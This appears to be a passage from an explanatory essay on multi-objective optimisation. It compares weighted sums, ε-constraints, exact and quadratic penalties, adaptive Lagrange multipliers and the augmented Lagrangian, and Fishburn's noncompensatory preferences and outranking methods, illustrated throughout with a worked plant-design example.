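Changing the formula can sometimes remove a dent. If the firm penalises the square of exposure, the three designs have penalties of 0.64k, k and 2.56k, and B wins when k is between about 10.3 and 11.1. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) considers generalised scores of this sort, which are meant to keep the advantages of linear weights while reaching options that linear weights miss. The penalty on squared exposure is still compensable, though, and the firm has to choose k from a range less than one unit wide.

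### Limits on the other objectives

The ε-constraint method optimises one objective and turns each of the others into a constraint, with a limit written as ε. Varying the limits produces different Pareto-optimal options. In the plant, the firm maximises profit under various exposure limits:

| Exposure limit | Most profitable permitted design |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.8 | None |
| From 0.8 to just under 1.0 | A |
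| From 1.0 to just under 1.6 | B |
| 1.6 or more | C |

The method finds B because it doesn't compare B with the line between A and C. The limit is a vertical line at 1.0 on the graph, and the firm chooses the highest point on the permitted side.

The ε-constraint method can reach every Pareto-optimal option. For any such option, the limits can be set to its own values on all objectives but one. If another option met those limits and did better on the remaining objective, it would be at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so the first option would not be Pareto-optimal. This argument doesn't require the front to be convex. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* names two typical ways to find the whole front, the ε-constraint method and Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point.

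A solution of the constrained problem need not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose a new design D has the same profit as B, 14, but an exposure of 0.9 rather than 1.0. With the limit at 1.0, B and D tie on profit, so a solver may return B although D is safer. Jakob and Blume give a test for Pareto-optimality. An option is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is a best solution for each objective in turn when the other objectives must be no worse than the option's own values. B passes when the firm maximises profit with exposure no greater than 1.0, but fails when the firm minimises exposure with profit no lower than 14, because D has lower exposure. With k objectives, the test requires k optimisations for every point on the front, which Jakob and Blume expect to take a lot of computation.

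Hasan notes that a unique solution is always Pareto-optimal. He states, citing earlier work, that a solution lying exactly at its limits must also be Pareto-optimal. The tie between B and D shows that this second claim needs further conditions, since B's exposure is exactly 1.0.

According to Ehrgott's lecture slides, a method of combining objectives should be correct, meaning it returns only efficient (Pareto-optimal) solutions, and complete, meaning it can find all of them. A weighted sum with positive weights is correct but incomplete. The ε-constraint method is complete, but a single run guarantees only that no other option is strictly better on every objective.

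Limits have the same units as the quantities they restrict, and Jakob and Blume expect specialists will often find them easier to estimate than weights. In Hasan's case study of face milling, where a rotating cutter planes a metal surface, the limit is a maximum roughness in micrometres. But a carelessly chosen limit can leave no solution, whereas a weighted sum always returns one. In the plant, for example, no option meets a limit below 0.8.

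### Earlier statements of the result

*ParetoChat* credits the weighted-sum method to Zadeh (1963). The usual reference for the ε-constraint method is a two-page note by Haimes and co-authors, *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971). As its title indicates, the note addresses the narrower problem of fitting a model to a system and optimising the system together.

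Linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal points in a non-convex region. The 1996 note on weighted criteria already described this as known, though a common reference is Das and Dennis (1997), *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, which describes weighted sums as a standard technique for generating the Pareto set. Ramirez and colleagues cite Ehrgott's textbook *Multicriteria Optimization* for both the failure and the remedy. They claim no new theorem, only an argument that brings scattered observations together and applies them to deep learning.

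### How far the criticism reaches

The criticism doesn't apply to a convex problem whose multipliers the modeller already knows, apart from the possible ties. In non-convex problems, it is hard to tell whether no suitable coefficient exists or nobody has found one yet. When Ramirez and colleagues searched for a coefficient that would switch off half of a network's parameters, values of 0.178, 0.221 and 0.274 left 54.2%, 50.5% and 46.9% of them active. The share changed gradually, and a workable coefficient existed. In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 coefficients they tried between 0 and 100 landed on 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next, 2.15, gave 75%. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a suitable value in between. Of their examples, only the cosine problem demonstrates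 a solution that no coefficient can reach.

If the solution still jumps when the weight is changed in smaller steps, the best permitted option may be one that no weight can find. In the plant, exposure drops from 1.6 to 0.8 as c goes from 24.9 to 25.1, and smaller steps give no values in between.

Replacing the weights with a constraint doesn't guarantee an easy solution either. On the cosine problem, the simplest method that adjusts the multiplier during the search also fails. Depending on ε, it circles the answer or stops at one end of the interval, and it converged only after Ramirez and colleagues damped the adjustments. In deep learning, developers often have to rely on noisy estimates of the constrained quantity from small batches of data, and solvers aren't guaranteed to find the global optimum of non-convex problems. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the penalised problem is just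 as noisy and non-convex, so switching to it only moves the difficulty to choosing the coefficient.

That reply is persuasive for neural networks, but not for every field. A computer can quickly find the shortest route through a road network, and the problem stays just as easy if a planner adds a fixed multiple of each road's toll to its length. But finding the shortest route whose total toll stays within a budget is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The planner can use weights to find some good routes quickly, but the best route within the budget may be unsupported, and finding it then requires solving the harder problem.

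## Can a large enough penalty do the work of a constraint?

A large enough penalty can lead to the same choice as a constraint when the list of options is fixed. With the score profit − c × violation, B beats C once c exceeds 26.7, and the firm builds the same plant it would have built under the exposure limit.

But the coefficient needed depends on which designs are being compared. Suppose the engineers replace the previous section's design D with a new D, which has a profit of 60 and an exposure of 1.6. The new D earns 46 more than B and has a violation of 0.6, so B now wins only if c exceeds 46/0.6, or about 76.7. A firm that had settled on a coefficient of 30 would build D, while a firm with an exposure limit of 1.0 would still build B.

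### How large is large enough?

Suppose the penalty is c for each unit above the limit, every violation is at least d units, and no violating option earns more than G beyond the most profitable permitted option. A violating option then gains at most G and loses at least c × d. If c is greater than G/d, the loss always exceeds the gain. Permitted options have no penalty, so the most profitable of them ranks first, as it would under a constraint.

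With D on the list, G is 46 and d is 0.6, which gives 76.7 again. The bound is exact here because no other violating design has a larger gain or a smaller violation than D. Usually the bound is higher than necessary. If the engineers added a design with a profit of 15 and an exposure of 1.01, d would fall to 0.01 and the bound would rise to 4,600. The true threshold is the largest ratio of gain to violation for any design, which would be only 1/0.01 = 100. To calculate this threshold, though, the firm must first solve the constrained problem to find the profit of the best permitted design.

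Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient coefficient is NP-hard in general. They study yes-or-no decisions subject to equations with whole-number coefficients, and they penalise the square of each violation. Each violation is a nonzero whole number, so its square is at least 1. This means d is 1 and any coefficient above G is sufficient. To estimate G, they take the objective value of any permitted option and subtract a lower bound on the objective without the constraints. On random test problems, this gave coefficients about a tenth the size of those from a common method, which adds up the absolute values of all the numbers in the objective.

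The penalty coefficient needed to enforce a constraint can depend more on the size of the smallest possible violation than on the gain from violating it. Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, analyses a problem with two whole-number objectives. Among the Pareto-optimal options, giving up one unit of the second objective always adds one unit to the first. The modeller maximises the first and requires the second to be at least ε. If ε is 7, the nearest forbidden level is 6, which falls short by 1 and adds 1 to the first objective, so any coefficient above 1 enforces the requirement. Setting ε to 6.01 permits the same options, but level 6 now falls short by only 0.01, so the coefficient must exceed 100. Zheng's general threshold is 1/(ε + 1 − ⌈ε⌉), where ⌈ε⌉ is ε rounded up.

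In some problems, no coefficient c makes a linear penalty large enough. If profit were 10 × exposure² and exposure could grow without bound, profit would eventually exceed c × violation for any c. Squaring the violation doesn't always help. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the example of minimising −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1. With a penalty of (c/2)(x₁ − 1)², the penalised objective has no minimum for any c below 10. At c = 20 it has a minimum at x₁ = 2 instead of the required x₁ = 1.

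In other problems, violations have no positive minimum size d. If the firm can choose any exposure, it can exceed the limit by as little as it likes, so G/d can't be used to set the penalty. Whether a penalty can replace the constraint then depends on the penalty's shape near the limit.

### Quadratic and absolute-value penalties

The simplest problem that shows the difference is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, and the Lagrange multiplier is also 1 because raising the limit raises the best x by the same amount.

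A quadratic penalty gives the score x − c(x − 1)² when x is above the limit of 1. The score is highest where its slope, 1 − 2c(x − 1), is zero, at x = 1 + 1/(2c). An absolute-value penalty gives the score x − c(x − 1) above the limit, with a slope of 1 − c. If c is greater than 1, this score falls as soon as x passes the limit, so the best choice is exactly 1.

| c | Best x, quadratic penalty | Best x, absolute-value penalty |
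| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | None, as the score rises for ever |
| 1 | 1.5 | Every x from 1 upwards ties |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1 |

The quadratic penalty leaves some violation at every finite coefficient, because a very small violation adds almost no penalty per unit, while the objective improves by 1 per unit. The absolute-value penalty, with coefficient c, adds c per unit from the start.

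The same chapter shows that no smooth penalty on the violation can avoid this. A smooth penalty that is zero when the constraint holds and never negative must be flat at zero violation, so at the constrained solution the total has the same slope as the original objective. That slope is usually not zero, because if it were, the constraint would not be affecting the solution. The total can therefore still improve, so the constrained solution isn't its optimum. An exact penalty, one that gives the constrained solution at a finite coefficient, must have a kink at the limit.

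This defect arises only when some options are very close to the limit. On the firm's list, the smallest violation is 0.6, so a penalty of c times the squared violation makes B win once c exceeds 46/0.36, about 128. For the same reason, Alessandroni and colleagues can square their violations and still recover the constrained solution.

### The exact-penalty theorem

The chapter states the general result for minimising a cost f subject to any number of constraints. The penalised function is f plus μ times the sum of the absolute violations. The theorem has two conditions:

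- x* is a strict local solution, meaning that it costs less than every other permitted point nearby.
- x* satisfies the first-order conditions, so the slopes of the cost and the constraints balance there, with multipliers λ*.

Then x* is a local minimum of the penalised function for every μ greater than the largest multiplier in absolute value. If x* also satisfies the second-order sufficient conditions, which concern curvature, it is a strict local minimum.

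In the version of the plant where profit is 20 × √exposure, the multiplier at the limit of 1.0 is 10. Because a penalty on the violation has a kink at the limit, any coefficient above 10 gives an exposure of exactly 1.0, whereas a penalty on exposure itself needs a coefficient of exactly 10 to give the same result.

However, this guarantee is local. It covers only small moves across the limit, and a distant option may improve the objective more per unit of violation. In the cosine problem, which no weighted sum can solve, a limit of 0.5 gives a multiplier of about 0.58. A violation penalty with a coefficient just above that makes the right answer a local minimum, but the far end of the interval still scores better. The right answer becomes the global minimum only when the coefficient exceeds √3, or about 1.73.

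For convex problems, Antczak proves that once the coefficient exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, the absolute-value penalty and the constrained problem have the same set of optimal solutions. In non-convex problems, a search can get stuck at a point that breaks the constraints but from which no small move reduces the total violation. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* calls this an infeasible stationary point, and raising the coefficient doesn't move the search away from it.

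### Trouble with very large coefficients

A modeller who doesn't know the threshold may pick an enormous coefficient. This does no harm when there are only three designs to compare, but it makes the optimum hard to find in larger problems.

With a quadratic penalty, the penalised function curves sharply across the limit, in proportion to the coefficient, and only gently along it. Such a function is called ill-conditioned. Steps short enough to be safe in the steep direction make little progress in the gentle one, and many standard methods perform poorly. Newton's method handles the uneven curvature better, but it relies on a local approximation that is accurate only in a very small region. The textbook remedy is to solve with a small coefficient first, then repeatedly raise it and solve again from the last solution. The chapter suggests multiplying the coefficient by 1.5 if the last round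 was hard and by 10 if it was easy.

Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh (2026), in *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization*, describe two further problems that arise when a solver must select exactly k items from a list. First, many solvers change one item at a time, so to swap one item for another they must pass through a selection that has one item too many or too few and carries the full penalty. Simulated annealing accepts a worse option with a probability that shrinks exponentially with how much worse it is, so a large coefficient almost stops it from moving between permitted selections. Second, quantum annealers accept numbers only within a fixed range. With a large penalty, the user has to scale all the numbers down so far that the hardware can no longer distinguish differences in the objective.

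Alessandroni and colleagues measured the effect on ten small portfolio problems, using a trapped-ion quantum computer. With the coefficient from the common recipe, the portfolios that met the budget were about as good as permitted ones picked at random. With the smaller coefficient, the machine was more than ten times as likely to return the best portfolio. *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (2026) also reports that an approximate solver with too high a coefficient returns permitted options that may be far from the best. This failure is easier to miss than a violation because the answer satisfies every constraint.

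Evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations, have the same difficulty. In *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) list the main kinds of penalty and the criticisms of each. Static penalties require many coefficients, one for each level of violation. Dynamic penalties grow as the search proceeds, and a good schedule is hard to devise. Adaptive penalties respond to feedback from the search but add parameters. The "death penalty" rejects every violating candidate, so it needs no coefficients, but it discards information those candidates could have given the search, and its success rate is low.

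### A price that adjusts itself

Instead of guessing a coefficient, the firm can let it respond to the result. Ramirez and colleagues describe the basic method, which alternates between two steps:

1. Measure the constrained quantity, subtract the limit, multiply the difference by a step size, and add the result to the coefficient. If the coefficient would fall below zero, set it to zero.
2. Improve the decision a little, treating the new coefficient as a fixed price on the quantity.

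The coefficient is now an estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a learned price, which rises when the cost exceeds the budget and can fall when the cost is below it.

Take the plant with a profit of 20 × √exposure again, and suppose the firm finds the best exposure at each price, which is 100/price². With a starting price of 5 and a step size of 2, the first rounds are:

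| Round | Price | Exposure | Exposure − 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 11.00 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 10.65 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 10.26 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The price overshoots once, then settles towards 10 while the exposure approaches 1.0. The firm never had to know the multiplier.

With the original designs A, B and C, the same method fails. Suppose the step size is 1. At a price of 24.9 the firm prefers C, whose excess of 0.6 raises the price to 25.5. The firm then prefers A, whose exposure is 0.2 below the limit, so the price falls to 25.3, 25.1 and finally 24.9, where the firm prefers C again and the cycle repeats forever. The average exposure over the cycle is exactly 1.0, but the firm never chooses B, because the method only tries weighted sums.

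Multipliers can also cycle in smooth problems. Suppose we maximise x subject to x ≤ 1, and let x change continuously at the rate 1 − λ and the multiplier λ at the rate x − 1. While x is above 1, the multiplier keeps rising, so it peaks when x returns to 1 and pushes x well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until x is back at 1, where it is at its lowest, and x overshoots again. The pair (x, λ) circles the solution (1, 1) without getting any closer.

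Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the update of the multiplier λ to integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. In their experiments, λ lagged the constrained quantity by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Following earlier work by Platt and Barr, they show that the decision variable obeys the equation of an oscillator. The damping comes from the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. The square-root plant has this curvature, so it settles. In the problem of maximising x, both functions are linear, so there is no damping.

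### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian supplies the missing damping by adding a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term. In the problem of maximising x, the rate of change of x becomes 1 − λ − c(x − 1). The extra term pushes x towards 1 from either side, like friction on a pendulum, so x and λ spiral in to the solution.

For the plant, the score is

profit − λ × (exposure − 1.0) − (c/2) × (exposure − 1.0)².

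(For designs far enough inside the limit, where λ + c × (exposure − 1.0) is negative, the score is instead profit + λ²/(2c), so that extra safety earns no further credit.) After each round, the firm adds c × (exposure − 1.0) to the price. With c = 60 and a starting price of zero, it reaches B in three rounds:

| Round | Price λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner | Next price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
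| 1 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 19.2 | C | 36 |
| 2 | 36 | 16 | 14 | −2.4 | A | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 13.6 | 14 | 4.8 | B | 24 |

B meets the limit exactly, so the price stops changing. No price selects B without the quadratic term, and the quadratic term alone would need c to be above 88.9. With c = 20, the combination selects B at prices between about 20.7 and 22, but updates of this size skip over that range, so the cycle continues.

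The method has firmer guarantees in smooth problems. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* proves that with the correct multipliers, and under conditions on the slopes and curvature at the solution, some finite coefficient makes the constrained solution a strict local minimum. With approximate multipliers, the error in the solution is at most proportional to the error in the multipliers divided by the coefficient. The modeller can improve the answer by improving the multiplier estimates, without an ever larger coefficient. In the chapter's example, the correct answer is (−1, −1) and the correct multiplier −0.5. A quadratic penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives about (−1.1, −1.1). Adding a rough multiplier estimate of −0.4 gives about (−1.02, −1.02).

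Kužel and colleagues use the same combination to keep coefficients small when selecting exactly k items. Suppose each missing item lowers the objective by at most 10 and each extra item raises it by at least 8. A quadratic penalty alone then needs a coefficient above 10 to be sure of preventing a shortfall. If the modeller also subtracts a credit of 9 for every item chosen, each missing or extra item lowers the objective by at most 1, so a quadratic coefficient just above 1 is enough. If each extra item instead raised the objective by at least 12, a credit of 11 would enforce the number without a quadratic term.

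Many people who train neural networks instead add damping by keeping the ordinary Lagrangian and adding a second term to the multiplier update, proportional to the latest change in the violation. When the violation is shrinking, this term is negative and slows the multiplier's growth. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that for equality constraints this method and the augmented Lagrangian method produce the same sequence of decisions. The changes in the violation add up to the current violation, so the multiplier always includes an amount proportional to it, just as the quadratic term would contribute. For inequality constraints, the paper proves that both methods converge to the same set of solutions. The equivalence holds only if the method takes a single gradient step on the decision variables between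 multiplier updates. More damping reduces the oscillation, but too much makes the problem ill-conditioned, as a large penalty coefficient does.

### The price of a hard limit

A firm with a hard limit also puts an implicit price on exposure, and near the limit that price is finite. In the square-root plant, the price is the multiplier, 10. An outsider who saw only the firm's small adjustments could mistake the limit for a penalty.

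The two firms respond differently when the market changes. Suppose demand doubles and profit becomes 40 × √exposure. The firm with the limit stays at an exposure of 1.0, and its multiplier rises from 10 to 20. A firm with a fixed penalty of 15 on the violation also had an exposure of 1.0 before the change, because 15 exceeded the multiplier of 10. The penalty is now too small, so the firm raises exposure to about 1.78. Design D had the same effect on the list of designs, raising the penalty needed to enforce the limit from 26.7 to 76.7.

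A penalty puts a fixed weight on violations and lets their size vary. Enforcing a constraint instead means fixing the limit and adjusting the weight, called a multiplier, to meet it. At any moment a large enough gain can outweigh a violation, but not indefinitely, because the multiplier keeps rising while the violation continues. Stooke and colleagues argue for adjusting the multiplier throughout training because the pressure on the constrained quantity can change as a learning system gets better at earning reward, so an earlier value may no longer be right. If nothing can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning sign.

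### Tuning a coefficient or a step size

An adjustable coefficient still requires someone to choose a step size. Ramirez and colleagues compared choosing a step size with choosing a fixed coefficient in two experiments. The fixed coefficients multiplied the constrained quantity itself, so the results don't apply to penalties on the constraint violation.

One experiment used seven runs to search for a penalty coefficient that would switch off half the parameters of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The search started with two extreme coefficients, then repeatedly took the midpoint between the closest two on a logarithmic scale.

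| Training run | Coefficient | Active parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Ramirez and colleagues, citing earlier work, say a constrained method can hit a target in one run. In their measurements, such a run took only 1.6% longer than a penalised one. The search shows how much work it takes to hit a target, but the target had little effect on accuracy. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, including the one that left only a quarter of the parameters active. The final network is still half a point over the limit.

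The second experiment used the classifier with the 70% target. The classifier had to sort 400 points into two equal classes, so giving one class an average probability of 70% conflicted with accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues took the 20 values that had all missed the target as fixed coefficients and used them as step sizes for an adjustable coefficient. Fifteen of them brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The other five, including zero, were too small for the coefficient to rise far enough during training. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% with the fixed coefficient that came closest, 2.15.

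As the researchers concede, a finer search might still find a fixed coefficient that works. It would probably lie between 1 and 2.15, two of the values they tried, because the adaptive coefficient ended at 1.83 in almost every successful run. The difference in accuracy also reflects a missed target, since a fixed coefficient that reached 70% could be just as accurate. The experiment does show that a wide range of step sizes leads the adaptive coefficient to the right value, while a fixed coefficient has to be close to that value from the start.

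A penalty on the shortfall below 70% might have done much better than the fixed coefficients tested. If the conditions of the exact-penalty theorem hold, any coefficient above 1.83 should make the constrained solution a local optimum, and six of the 20 values are above that threshold. The experiments did not include this comparison.

Ramirez and colleagues also answer several objections to their position. One is that a fixed penalty is convenient because it gives a single quantity to minimise with standard tools. They reply that an adjustable penalty weight works with most of those tools. Another is that moderate tuning often produces an acceptable result. They agree, but say that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement that nobody may relax. They also accept that damping changes in the weight adds settings to tune.

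Their last objection, that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, applies whether training uses a penalty or a constraint.

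## What follows if preferences allow no compensation at all?

The penalties in the previous section all trade violations against other objectives at some rate, whether fixed or adjustable. A rule at the opposite extreme has no such rate and depends only on which option is better on each objective, not by how much. If such a rule ranks options consistently and every objective has at least three levels, it must be lexicographic, using each objective only to break ties on those before it.

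### Fishburn's definition

Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, calls the objectives attributes. One level of an attribute is better than another if the firm prefers it whenever two options are otherwise the same, whatever their other levels are. For options x and y, let P(x, y) be the set of attributes on which x has the better level, and P(y, x) the set on which y does. Preferences are noncompensatory if, for any four options,

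If P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z), then the firm prefers x to y exactly when it prefers z to w.

Two comparisons with the same pattern of advantages must therefore have the same result. A weighted sum usually fails this test. With a coefficient of 20 on the violation, C scores 18 and beats B, which scores 14. If C's profit were 20 instead of 30, C would score 8 and lose, even though the same option would still have more profit and the other less exposure.

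If the firm prefers B to C under a noncompensatory rule, it must also prefer a plant with a profit of 1 and an exposure of 1.59 to one with a profit of a million and an exposure of 1.60. Fishburn thinks noncompensatory preferences are probably much less common than compensatory ones, but that they are a useful guide or a realistic description in many situations.

He also warns that his definition permits a kind of compensation, despite its name. Attribute 1 may outweigh attributes 2 and 3 separately, while 2 and 3 together outweigh 1. Suppose the firm uses Condorcet's pairwise rule with a weight of 3 for exposure and 2 each for profit and water use. No gain in profit alone or saving of water alone can make up for a higher exposure. But a design that earns slightly more and uses slightly less water wins by 4 to 3, however much higher its exposure is.

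### Why three levels force a strict priority

Fishburn's definition does not require preferences to be consistent with one another, but his theorem requires them to form a weak order. In a weak order, any two options are either ranked or tied, and both preferences and ties carry over. For example, if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z. Under the theorem, noncompensatory preferences over all combinations of levels are lexicographic if they form a weak order and every attribute has at least three strictly ranked levels.

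The proof changes the levels while keeping the pattern of advantages fixed. Let each attribute have levels 1, 2 and 3, with 3 the best.

The first step is to show that no two attributes can be equally important. If attributes 1 and 2 were, the firm would be indifferent between two options whenever each was better on one of them. Among the options (2, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 2), the first two would then tie, because each is better on one attribute. The second and third would tie for the same reason, so the first and third should tie as well. But (2, 3) is better than (1, 2) on both attributes, so the firm must prefer it.

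The second step rules out the coalition in Fishburn's warning. Suppose attribute 1 outweighs attribute 2 and also outweighs attribute 3.

| Option | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The firm prefers x to y because x is better on attribute 1 and y is better only on attribute 2. It prefers y to z because y is better on attribute 1 and z is better only on attribute 3. It must then prefer x to z, although z is better on both 2 and 3. Since the preference depends only on which option is better on each attribute, and not on by how much, attribute 1 outweighs the other two together in every comparison.

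Fishburn carries out both steps for attribute sets of any size. If there are no ties or cycles among the attributes, they form a strict ranking, and by the second step, each attribute outweighs all the lower ones combined. The preferred option is therefore the one that is better on the highest-ranked attribute where the two differ, which is the lexicographic rule.

The second step depends on the middle level of attribute 1. The fall from 3 to 1 happens in two stages, each of which outweighs a gain on a different attribute. The rule gives a fall from 3 to 1 no more weight than a fall from 3 to 2, so the single comparison of x with z has to produce the same result as the two stages.

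For the plant, the theorem leaves two possible rankings: A, B, C if exposure has priority, and C, B, A if profit does. B comes first in neither, just as it never came first when the firm penalised exposure itself. The remedy is also the same, which is to rank violations instead of exposures. A and B then tie on the first attribute, profit breaks the tie, and the order becomes B, A, C.

### Pass/fail requirements

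The theorem does not apply to a set of pass-or-fail constraints, because each has only two levels. Suppose the firm awards 3 points for meeting the exposure limit, 2 for meeting a water limit and 2 for meeting a noise limit. The totals give a consistent ranking, and a plant that meets only the water and noise limits ranks above one that meets only the exposure limit, by 4 points to 3.

This rule is a weighted sum with finite weights, which most specialists would call compensatory. It also satisfies Fishburn's definition of noncompensatory preferences, because all advantages on a given pass/fail attribute are the same size. Showing that a rule is noncompensatory in Fishburn's sense therefore does not show that it protects any particular requirement.

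The theorem's conclusion partly holds again once profit is added. Suppose a firm has one pass/fail requirement, and meeting it is exactly as important as having the higher profit. A compliant plant earning 10 would then tie with a non-compliant one earning 20, and also with a non-compliant one earning 30. The two non-compliant plants would therefore have to tie with each other, but the firm prefers the one that earns 30. Either the requirement or profit must therefore have strict priority. With two requirements, the firm can also count how many each design meets and use profit only to break ties. Both requirements then come before profit, but neither comes before the other.

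### Majorities and cycles

A firm that finds a strict priority too severe can instead give up consistency. The simplest such rule prefers whichever option is better on more attributes. With three attributes and 3 again the best level, it gives:

| Comparison | Better on attributes | Worse on attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| (2, 1, 3) beats (1, 3, 2) | 1 and 3 | 2 |
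| (1, 3, 2) beats (3, 2, 1) | 2 and 3 | 1 |

This is Condorcet's voting paradox with attributes in place of voters. Every option loses to another, so none is best. If the firm compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever arranges the comparisons can choose the result.

A series of majority improvements can even make matters worse on every attribute. If each attribute is scored from 1 to 6, with 6 the best, then (5, 5, 1) beats (4, 4, 4), (6, 1, 2) beats (5, 5, 1), and (1, 2, 3) beats (6, 1, 2). Each move improves two of the three attributes, but the last option is worse than the first on all three. This is possible because the rule ignores the size of changes, and the loss in each move is larger than the gains.

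Dropping the consistency requirement for ties alone does not help much. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2001), in *A characterization of strict concordance relations*, consider rules that compare the set of attributes favouring one option with the set favouring the other. They require strict preferences to be transitive, so that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C, but they do not require this of ties. If each attribute has three ranked levels, and the rule prefers at least one option to another, some group of attributes forms an oligarchy. An option that is better on every attribute in the group always wins, and an option that is better on at least one of them never loses.

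If the group has a single member, that attribute decides every comparison in which the options differ on it. If the group contains every attribute, the firm prefers one design to another only when no attribute favours the other, which leaves A, B and C unranked. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare Fishburn's condition to an assumption in Arrow's theorem on voting, where power also ends up with very few voters.

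### Concordance and veto thresholds

Some practical methods allow the cycles. Examples are the first ELECTRE method, which Roy introduced in 1968, and TACTIC, which Vansnick introduced in 1986. Both are outranking methods, which compare options in pairs. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005) write in *An axiomatic approach to TACTIC* that these methods are attractive because the analyst does not have to question the decision-maker at length about trade-offs.

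The methods apply two tests. The concordance test asks whether the attributes in favour of an option are important enough compared with those against it. The non-discordance test asks whether any attribute is too strongly against it. In TACTIC, the firm prefers x to y if

Σ wᵢ over P(x, y) > ρ × Σ wⱼ over P(y, x) + ε,

and no attribute vetoes the preference. Each w is a positive weight. The multiplier ρ is at least 1 and sets how large the majority must be, and ε is an additional margin, zero or more. Each attribute also has two thresholds. A difference counts for or against an option only if it exceeds the preference threshold. A veto occurs if x is worse than y by more than the veto threshold.

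ELECTRE I builds a relation of "at least as good as" instead of strict preference. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2013), in *On the relationship between strict and non-strict outranking relations*, give a modern version. Option x is at least as good as y if no attribute vetoes the claim and the attributes on which x is no worse than y, allowing for the preference threshold, carry at least a share s of the total weight, where s lies between one-half and 1. The firm is indifferent between two options if each is at least as good as the other, and the options are incomparable if neither is. TACTIC does not distinguish indifference from incomparability.

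To see what a veto does, add a design E to the list, along with figures for water use, where less is better:

| Design | Profit | Exposure | Water use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 14 | 1.0 | 9 |
| E | 22 | 1.3 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 1.6 | 5 |

Let all weights be 1, ρ be 1.5, the veto threshold for exposure be 0.5, and ε and the preference thresholds be zero. C is better than B on profit and water use, whose combined weight of 2 exceeds 1.5 × 1, so C passes the concordance test. But C's exposure is 0.6 higher than B's, so the veto applies and C is not preferred to B. No increase in C's profit or in the weight on profit can change that.

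However, the veto does not put B ahead of C. B is better only on exposure, and 1 does not exceed 1.5 × 2, so the firm has no preference between them. A lexicographic rule that compared violations first would have chosen B.

The veto threshold also differs from a limit because it applies to the gap between two designs rather than the level of either. E's exposure is 0.3 higher than B's, which is too small a gap for a veto, and the firm prefers E to B even though E exceeds the limit of 1.0. C's exposure is 0.3 higher than E's, so the firm likewise prefers C to E. If the firm then eliminates every design that it likes less than some other design, only C is left. The veto prevents a direct move from B to C but allows the move through E. As Bouyssou and Pirlot stress, outranking methods need a further procedure to turn pairwise results into a recommendation. The firm would have to choose one that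 avoids this outcome or remove E and C beforehand.

Thresholds can break cycles by removing preferences between options. In the majority cycle above, each winner is two levels worse on one attribute than the option it beats, so a veto threshold of one level blocks all three preferences. Setting ρ to 2 does the same. Either change removes the cycle but leaves the firm with no preference among the three options.

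Preference thresholds can also create cycles. Suppose exposure has a weight of 2, profit has a weight of 1, ρ is 1, and differences in exposure of up to 0.15 do not count. A design halfway between A and B has a profit of 12 and an exposure of 0.9. The firm prefers it to A because its profit is higher and the difference in exposure is too small to count. The firm prefers B to the halfway design for the same reason. But A's exposure is 0.2 lower than B's, which does count, so the firm prefers A to B.

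### Three sizes of difference

TACTIC shows that Fishburn's definition excludes some rules that ignore the size of advantages. Suppose the three weights are 3, 2 and 0.5, ρ is 1 and ε is 1. Attribute 3 can never decide a comparison alone, because 0.5 is less than the margin of 1. Under Fishburn's definition, no level of attribute 3 is therefore better than another, so the attribute should never affect a comparison. But an option that is better only on attribute 1 does not beat one that is better only on attribute 2, because 3 does not exceed 2 + 1. If the first option is also better on attribute 3, it wins, because 3.5 exceeds 3.

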